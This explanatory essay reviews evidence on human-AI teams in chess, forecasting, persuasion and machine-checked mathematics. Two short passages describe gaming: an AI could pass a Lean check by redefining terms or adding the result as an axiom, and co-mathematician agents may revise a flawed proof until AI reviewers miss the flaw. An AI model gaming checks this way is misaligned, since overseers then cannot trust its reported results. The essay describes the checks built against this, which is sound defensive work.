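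As Leela got stronger, these gains shrank and then disappeared. An "oracle" that simulated the rest of the game after each recommendation could still improve on Leela by occasionally taking Maia's move. So some human moves were still useful, but the realistic managers could not identify them. The oracle's results exaggerate what a person could contribute, because it had information about how the opponent would reply.

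### Measuring the quality of play

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, compared real teams with engines by studying their moves instead of their results. His slides *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess* (2014) describe the method. A strong engine first gives a value to every reasonable move in each position. A statistical model then estimates how likely a player of a given skill is to choose each move, and Regan adjusts the skill settings until the model matches the player's actual choices. He applies those settings to a fixed set of 8,316 positions and converts the score into an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, so he can compare players who have never met.

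On the Elo scale only differences matter. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average, this share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating advantage of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, applied the method to three freestyle finals from 2007 and 2008 and to games that leading engines of the same period played without human help. They added engine games from 2013 for comparison.

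| Games | Rating, all moves | Rating, moves up to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Human-engine teams, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

The teams were rated 121 points above the engines of their own time, a lead that would give them about 67% of the points in a match. But the engines played much longer games, and their late moves lowered their rating. Without the moves after the sixtieth, the lead falls to 56 rating points, or about 58% of the match points. Regan and colleagues still thought the teams were better, but with less statistical confidence.

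Even the smaller figure seems uncertain, because the ratings came from Rybka 3 and many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. Regan had warned about this possible bias on his web page *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, where he repeated an older study using Stockfish 4 to evaluate the moves. In that version, teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's top-ranked move, but their average error was slightly worse than that of computers playing alone.

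The judging engine's top move is easier to find in some positions than in others. Regan and colleagues found that people steered games towards positions with one clearly best move, even with engines advising them. Their model predicted that a player rated 2500 would find the judging engine's top move 54.5% of the time in the teams' positions, compared with 50% in positions from the engines' own games. Some of the teams' agreement with the judging engine therefore comes from the positions they reached.

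Regan and colleagues concluded from the 2013 ratings that the teams had lost their lead, but the ratings don't quite establish this. They show that engines had nearly caught up with the teams of five years earlier, whereas a team in 2013 would have had the 2013 engines too. A freestyle event held by the website InfinityChess in early 2014 gave a better comparison. Regan and colleagues reported a preliminary analysis of it in a footnote, finding that people again made the games more forcing but no longer seemed to improve on the quality of the engines' play. This is the most direct evidence that the human partner had stopped adding strength, but it is weak.

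### Correspondence chess

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines but requires them to decide their own moves. The ICCF page *World Championship 29 Final* lists the time limit as ten moves in 50 days. If any form of competitive chess leaves room for a human contribution, it should be this one.

CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America, publishes the results of each world championship final. The shares below come from its counts of games.

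| World final | Games | Draws | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 120 | 90 | 75.0% |
| 26th | 136 | 112 | 82.4% |
| 27th | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 136 | 116 | 85.3% |
| 29th | 136 | 123 | 90.4% |
| 30th | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |

The drop in the draw rate in the 32nd final is misleading, because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. A contributor to the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of those losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were even. Of the 120 games that did not involve that player, 116 (97%) were draws. Jon Edwards won the final with two wins and no losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he attributed the result partly to "considerable fortune". In 1996 he had won a North American event with nine more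 wins than losses.

Fewer games have had a winner since then. According to a contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, the 33rd final, which began in 2022, had produced 126 draws and no wins, and the 2024 Candidates tournament had produced 136 draws and one win. These figures are unofficial.

None of this proves that people no longer matter in chess, because results stop distinguishing between players as play nears perfection. Most strong players believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, even a perfect team can only draw with an opponent who avoids serious mistakes. Draws also became more common among unaided humans as they improved. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that three quarters of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with fewer than a quarter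 of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches.

Correspondence players still say their work feels difficult. In *With perfect play, chess is a draw* (2026), a player with an ICCF rating of 2518 writes that the route to a draw is sometimes almost invisible. Edwards once spent 38 moves forcing an opponent to push a pawn one square, a plan he thought no computer would find, but he did not go on to win. Such accounts may be accurate, but players cannot easily tell whether their engine would have held the same positions without their help.

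The Lichess discussion includes a game lost by a player with an engine, who made a capture that even a weak engine immediately recognises as a blunder. One contributor used the game as evidence that engines can still improve. Another replied that the only problem was that a human had overruled the engine. Someone in the thread suggested a simple experiment, which was to enter an ICCF event, let Stockfish spend three minutes on each move, and see whether it draws every game, but he didn't know anybody who could be bothered to do it.

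Organisers have tried to reduce the number of draws. Engine tournaments start from unbalanced openings, which each engine plays once with white and once with black, and a post in *ICCF tries to value draws* describes a correspondence event that does the same. Readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* discussed another proposal, which would give three points to the side ahead in material at the end of a drawn game and one point to the other. These changes could separate strong correspondence players from weaker ones, but to show whether people help, organisers would also have to enter an engine with no human partner.

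### Human-AI teams outside chess

Chess, like Go, is unusually favourable to machines because an engine can practise as much as it needs. The rules are also exact, both sides see the whole board, and the goal is fixed in advance, so a person can't help by choosing a better question. But Cowen thought human partners would stop adding value in ordinary jobs too. He imagined someone who adds value for thirteen years by catching a computer's mistakes on medical scans, takes longer each year to find one, and then one day adds nothing.

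The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The paper combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine them, it uses Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

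| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where humans alone were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, people did better with AI than without it, but the better of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

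The freestyle tournaments do not fit this pattern neatly, because the best teams seem to have beaten engines that were already better than grandmasters. The chess players had chosen to specialise in working with engines, had a long time for each move and could consult several engines at once, whereas many participants in the experiments were students or online workers with little practice at the task. People who know a stronger machine well can probably add to its performance for a while.

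The design of the experiments may also have held the teams back. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and their average result was slightly positive but very uncertain. Most comparisons involved choosing from a fixed list of answers. In tasks such as writing or making images, teams did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (g = 0.19), but the confidence interval includes zero. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

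Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, treat the analysis as the largest synthesis available, but warn that most of its experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect people to move towards specifying tasks and checking results, though they add that labour-market data barely show this shift so far. Better AI could raise the −0.54 if its explanations are good, or lower it if people find its mistakes harder to spot, and experiments on older classifiers can't show which will happen.

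### Good enough to help, good enough to replace

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why a machine might first help people and later do better without them. In the model, a person and an AI both estimate an unknown quantity, such as how ill a patient is, and each is more accurate the more clues they have. The overlap, k, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

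Two sources can be worth far more than one when they overlap little. Suppose that a disease affects one person in 1,000, and that a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If a patient consults only one and is flagged, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

Trouble starts when the clues overlap and the person doesn't allow for it. A doctor who has read an X-ray may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, although the AI was looking at the same X-ray. Psychologists and economists call this correlation neglect. Let b stand for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h for the precision of the person's clues and a for that of the AI's. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a higher figure means a more accurate estimate. The expected squared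 errors are

person alone: 1 / (b + h)

AI alone: 1 / (b + a)

person with AI: 1/T + 2ka/T², where T = b + h + a

The last term is the loss from overlap, including the loss from double-counted evidence. It is zero when k is zero. If more than half of the AI's clues are already familiar to the person, a weak AI does harm, and an AI helps only when a exceeds (b + h)(2k − 1). Above a second, higher value of a, the AI alone is more accurate than the person using it. The table shows both thresholds when b and h are 1, so an AI with precision 1 has as much information as the person.

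| Overlap | AI helps the person above | AI alone is best above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any level | 2.56 |
| 50% | any level | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 25% overlap, a person still improves an AI that has twice as much information as they do, and the freestyle teams seem to have been in this position. With 60% overlap, the AI becomes useful as an adviser once it has 0.40 times as much information as the person, and it no longer needs the person at 1.21 times. Once overlap reaches 75%, combining the two never helps, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mostly on the field and stays about the same as AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same kinds of information. A new sensor or a change in what doctors examine would alter it.

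In this model, the person is eventually replaced only because they make mistakes in combining the two sources. Someone who combined them perfectly would always add something, however good the AI became, as long as they had at least one clue that it lacked. Training people to recognise shared evidence would therefore keep them useful for longer, as would an AI that reported only what its user did not already know. The model also leaves out the cost of the person's time, so even a very small improvement counts in their favour.

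It applies only loosely to chess, where both partners see the whole board but differ in how well they can work out a position's consequences. It suits medicine better, since a doctor can notice things about a patient that nobody has recorded. Amin and colleagues have not yet measured the overlap in any real field, and until someone does, nobody can say how long the useful interval will last.

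## Forecasting and persuasion: two predictions made in advance

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people, as it does at chess, in few real-world tasks. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they made predictions about forecasting and persuasion, their two examples of tasks in which people already perform close to the limit.

They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They admitted that both predictions need some care, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion and poor calibration in forecasting.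 A forecaster is poorly calibrated if, for example, events they call 90% likely happen only 70% of the time.

To prove the two predictions wrong, an AI would have to beat trained people by a worthwhile margin, either at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to agree to requests that harm them. Most of the evidence since the predictions were made concerns other kinds of questions and requests.

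### AI and superforecasters

The Brier score is a common way to score forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a version of this score on ForecastBench, a continually updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions, half taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites and half generated by software from data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*.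 The institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

By July 2026 the gap had more or less closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, 41% of the time. This does not prove that the two are equal, but the institute thinks the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

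Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no AI had done before. As late as April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on every kind of question. In August, Cassi's system led by only one point, 76.6 to 75.6, on ForecastBench's Brier Index. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Forecasting 50% on every question scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100.

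Those figures come from Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. Dominus points out that every forecaster, human or machine, sees the market's price for the event, taken ten days before the forecast is due. A forecaster who copied that price would score about 70.9. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None beat it convincingly once Dominus allowed for lucky results across 527 tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

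Seeing the market price helps a weak forecaster a lot. The institute's own basic models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still worse than copying the price. Those models had no access to news, so the experiment doesn't show much about how the leading systems would do without the price, which they may need much less. But as long as they receive it, their scores partly reflect the judgement of the people who trade on these markets.

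Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim on other grounds. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself concedes that its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams consistently do better than individuals. It also objects to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

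These objections matter for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about elections and similar events and which they make most confidently about teams. ForecastBench includes questions on armed conflict, but its rankings mix them with questions on share prices and economic statistics. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which will address the objection about the age of the human forecasts but not necessarily the others.

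Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters kept the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one confident, correct forecast is weak evidence of better judgement.

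### Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting website Metaculus has a more recent human comparison. It asks a team of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to answer some of the same questions as AI bots before anyone knows the outcomes, and hides the Pros' answers from the bots. It then combines the Pros' forecasts into one and the best bots' forecasts into another, usually by taking the median. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

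100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the Pros were more accurate. The table combines figures from a Metaculus synthesis, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), with Metaculus' later analysis of the spring 2026 tournament.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
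| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave 50% to an outcome that the Pros gave 61%. With a score of −1.3, the Pros would have given that outcome a little under 51%. The bots did not visibly gain on the Pros over the first four tournaments, which covered a year, but they had nearly matched them by the next comparison, in early 2026.

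The latest comparison used 99 questions. Typical subjects in the tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing. The many categories included geopolitics and elections, but Metaculus broke down the scores by question format, not topic. The bots trailed the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and led on numerical ones (+3.5), but there were only 21 numerical questions, so that lead may be luck. The Pros did better on 64% of all questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger.

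The bots did worse individually than as a group. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Individual rankings are less reliable than team results because luck affects them more, but this one suggests that the bots' team result was partly due to pooling. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and adding weaker bots beyond that made the team worse.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre building. Those whose forecasts stayed closest to the truth for longest won the most points. The winning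 bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup is a weaker test than the contest with the Pros. Anyone can enter, so the human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters available, and the questions all resolve within about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, describes AI's recent Cup placings as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. Some Cup questions are geopolitical, and to answer one of them, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's documents. But the Cup ranks entrants on all the questions together, including those on crude oil and hantavirus.

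### Where people still come in

The Ethiopian example shows what AI does well. A year earlier, the same writer had doubted that language models could compete with skilled forecasters, because they did not seem good at producing new insights. He still thinks they lack the feel for events that people get from living, but he now believes this matters less, since people often use judgement in place of research that would take them too long, and an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

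A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the AI firm FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. Developers can also wipe a bot's memory and rerun it on old questions to see which changes would have helped, which nobody can do with a person. But tests on old questions can be unreliable. In its synthesis, Metaculus distrusts several earlier claims that AI had matched the best forecasters, because the researchers tested the AI on events that had already happened, and news of the outcomes may have leaked into what it read.

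It is harder to say whether people still improve the result. The synthesis cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. This is augmentation, but it does not show whether their forecasts were better than the assistant's own. At the forecasting firm Mantic, Yann Riviere treats the company's AI as a fellow professional whose forecasts help him improve his own. He thinks people keep an edge on questions that take years to resolve, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

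People also choose most of the questions. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, says the most advanced systems can already write their own questions and assign probabilities to the answers. But decision makers often want to know what would happen if they took some action, such as how a cut in police funding would affect crime. The experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was improving at such conditional questions but was still worse than top superforecasters.

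*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) did test people and AI together, in a tournament on business ventures. The ventures were 30 American technology projects then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. Each AI model compared every project with every other, in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and predicted which would raise more. The human competitors were 346 managers recruited online and three investors with business degrees, who saw the same information.

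The researchers then compared the predicted rankings with the actual one, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guessing. People scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74, putting about 79% of pairs in the right order. Neither averaging several forecasters nor combining human and AI forecasts improved on the best model. This fits the broader finding that when people work with an AI that is better than they are, the result is usually worse than the AI's alone.

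With only 30 projects, the true figure for Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The people were experienced managers, not trained forecasters, and they had only the information that a language model could read, whereas an investor would normally meet the founders. So the tournament is good evidence that AI judges written pitches better than managers do, but it is not evidence about geopolitical forecasting or teams of superforecasters.

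### How much can anyone know?

Even a clear AI win would not reveal how close forecasters are to the limit. Suppose that, on all the evidence available, an event has probability q, and a forecaster says p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. If q is 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and someone who says 80% averages 0.22. A contest can show that one forecaster scores better than another, but we can't observe q, so we can't subtract the irreducible part. An AI and a team of people with equal scores may both be near the best possible score or both far from it.

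Scientists know roughly how far ahead some events can be forecast. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. There is no comparable figure for elections or wars. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses films, whose takings can already be roughly predicted from screen counts and search traffic. The essay argues that better forecasting probably won't work miracles, but that there is room for further ordinary gains.

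The forecasting prediction has not failed so far. The best AI systems have matched strong groups of human forecasters on mixed, short-term questions, but have not meaningfully outperformed them. The prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it remains largely untested, because none of these contests scores geopolitical questions separately against a team that discusses and updates its forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) collects forecasts from political experts, the Metaculus crowd and three AI firms, which could eventually allow a closer comparison, though its expert survey covers only six of the main events. The prediction could fail fairly soon if the spring 2026 result reflects a trend, but if people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots' progress should slow at about the level of the best teams.

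### Talking people round

The evidence on persuasion looks worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The researchers, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published their plans before collecting data.

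In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political. The table gives each group's effect and how much larger AI's effect was, on the 100-point scale.

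| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the last row, 43 of them came back and spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance. None of the individual persuaders in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI.

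The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and machine, the number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false.

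This makes speed much more important than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. A policy discussion does not need fast reactions, but a debater who can put more than five times as many words into each reply, with almost no delay, still has an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that slow writing is the sort of minor human weakness they were unsure how to count, or that simple tools would remove it. The experiment doesn't rule out the second answer, because Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. This also stopped debaters from pasting in prepared arguments, which the researchers acknowledge may have slowed people down.

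When the researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

Changing an opinion costs the participant nothing, however, and earlier research had found that changing people's attitudes does not always change their behaviour, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. Compared with people who had a non-political chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on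 a new decision about donating.

Canvassers normally talk to people rather than type, so the setting favoured the AI. Even so, the AI beat trained professionals by a substantial margin at something close to their own job. This result would count against a prediction that AI cannot out-persuade trained people in general, at least in writing and over a few minutes.

The prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest, and donating £1 is not clearly against anyone's interest. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection in 2025 to an earlier study in which an AI asked people to give up a £20 bonus for charity, on the grounds that people often donate voluntarily. The AI in the newer study was instructed to share information about what a donation would achieve, and someone who gives 21p more after hearing it may be acting on values they already had.

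Their second prediction is therefore still untested. The donation result makes it harder to hold with confidence, because the same speed and volume of claims might also help a fraudster, whose victims would be no better at spotting false ones. But people may also become much harder to persuade when they stand to lose something that matters to them, which would shrink the threefold advantage over canvassers. Researchers can hardly test this by trying to talk volunteers into serious harm, so the better evidence may have to come from real fraud, if investigators can compare how often targets give in to AI systems and to human swindlers.

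## Mathematics: proofs checked by machine

A mathematical proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows from earlier steps or from axioms, the few statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Checking the steps requires no experiment, so a machine can do it. By contrast, nobody can score a forecast until the event has happened, and a test of persuasion needs people to persuade.

Programs called proof assistants can check mathematical proofs. A person or an AI writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows. In 2026 the AI companies mostly used a proof assistant called Lean. A proof on paper that two even numbers add up to an even number can say that if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n), and leave the reader to fill in the rest. In Lean, the proof must use an exact definition of "even" and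 cite a rule that justifies the rearrangement. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contains many such definitions and rules. As SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, the proof either compiles or it doesn't, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

An AI can therefore try a proof, find out within the same session which step fails, and try again without anyone having to read anything in between. This is why the whole cycle could be automated earlier in mathematics than in fields that depend on laboratories or customers.

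### A loop with a budget

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built such a loop to see what AI does unaided. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested it on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Bloom chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them.

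The AI receives a conjecture written in Lean and must prove either the conjecture or its negation. It works on an isolated computer with programming tools and 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. It can write part of a proof, compile it, read the errors and try again until it succeeds, has spent $300 or has run for 72 hours.

An AI could also pass the check without solving the problem, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or by adding the result as an axiom. A separate program, Comparator, therefore checks that the submission proves the original statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It also runs the proof through the kernel again, out of the AI's reach. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the barrier around it.

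They also have to make sure that the Lean statement says what Erdős meant. Volunteers had already translated 50 of the conjectures, and software translated the other 18, which Bloom then checked against the originals. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and a translator who forgets this may produce a conjecture that is easy to prove but unrelated to the original. The original can also be vague, as in one Erdős problem that uses the word "density" without saying which of several definitions applies. An earlier AI agent disproved the conjecture on one reading and proved it on another, while a third reading remains open.

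Five AI models had one attempt at each conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two, in 15 and 16 hours, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then let Astra try again, often with a larger budget. The table lists every conjecture Astra solved in any attempt.

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
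| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 full attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

The best model failed 97% of the time on the Erdős problems that Bloom selected for difficulty. That score may understate its mathematical ability, because an AI can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on results that Mathlib lacks. Noah Smith had written in Noahpinion that Erdős problems were now "almost child's play" for the best models, which may be fair for the easier ones. According to Bloom, many of the problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

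That result was soon out of date. By 29 October, the running list in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) showed 17 of the 68 as solved. Many of the new solutions came from a large collection of AI mathematics that OpenAI released that month.

### A workbench for mathematicians

Google designed its AI co-mathematician to help mathematicians with their own research. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, argue that people should judge mathematical AI as a system with a human in the loop. They use "human in the loop" more loosely than usual, because the mathematician approves the research question and goals but not each action.

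A coordinating agent first asks what the user wants to prove. Once the user approves the goals, other agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs in parallel. They write up their work with margin notes that explain where each claim came from. Several AI reviewers must approve a report before the agents can mark it finished. If the work stalls, the coordinator can ask the user for an idea, and the user can step in at any time.

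The mathematician Marc Lackenby used it on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. Mathematicians can describe a group by listing some basic elements and the rules they obey. For example, a single element a with the rule a⁵ = 1 describes a group of five elements, and without the rule the group becomes infinite. If the list also included the redundant rule a¹⁰ = 1, removing either rule would leave a finite group. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which every rule is needed to keep it finite.

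The system set some agents to prove this and others to disprove it. One of them produced a proof, which an AI reviewer marked as flawed. Lackenby thought the proof's strategy was very clever, and when he read the reviewer's objection, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof. Lackenby generalised it, and a final AI review caught two minor mistakes in his version.

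This looks like synergy, since the agents gave Lackenby the strategy but their proof had a gap. But Zheng and colleagues picked the case to show what the tool can do, and they say that other users found it less effective. Lackenby thought it worked best for people who already know the area. Another user, Semon Rezchikov, valued it for showing him that one approach, on which he could easily have spent a week, was a dead end.

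Without human input, the co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an Epoch test of research-level problems with known answers. This was a record as of May 2026. The model it was based on had solved 19%.

Lean checks none of its proofs, which are written in ordinary mathematical prose. Zheng and colleagues say that an agent that cannot repair a flawed argument may keep revising it until the AI reviewers no longer notice the flaw, and that a human reader may struggle to find it too. They say this is fairly rare. Lean would prevent it wherever the agents could write the proof formally, but much current research uses results that nobody has yet added to Mathlib.

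### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and followed one fixed procedure for most of the results. It sorted them into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The average result needed about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

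Lean has checked formal proofs of about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors, and promised to correct them and add more formal proofs.

The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign, the kind of error Lean catches, had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company credits its own audit with finding the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*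 (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

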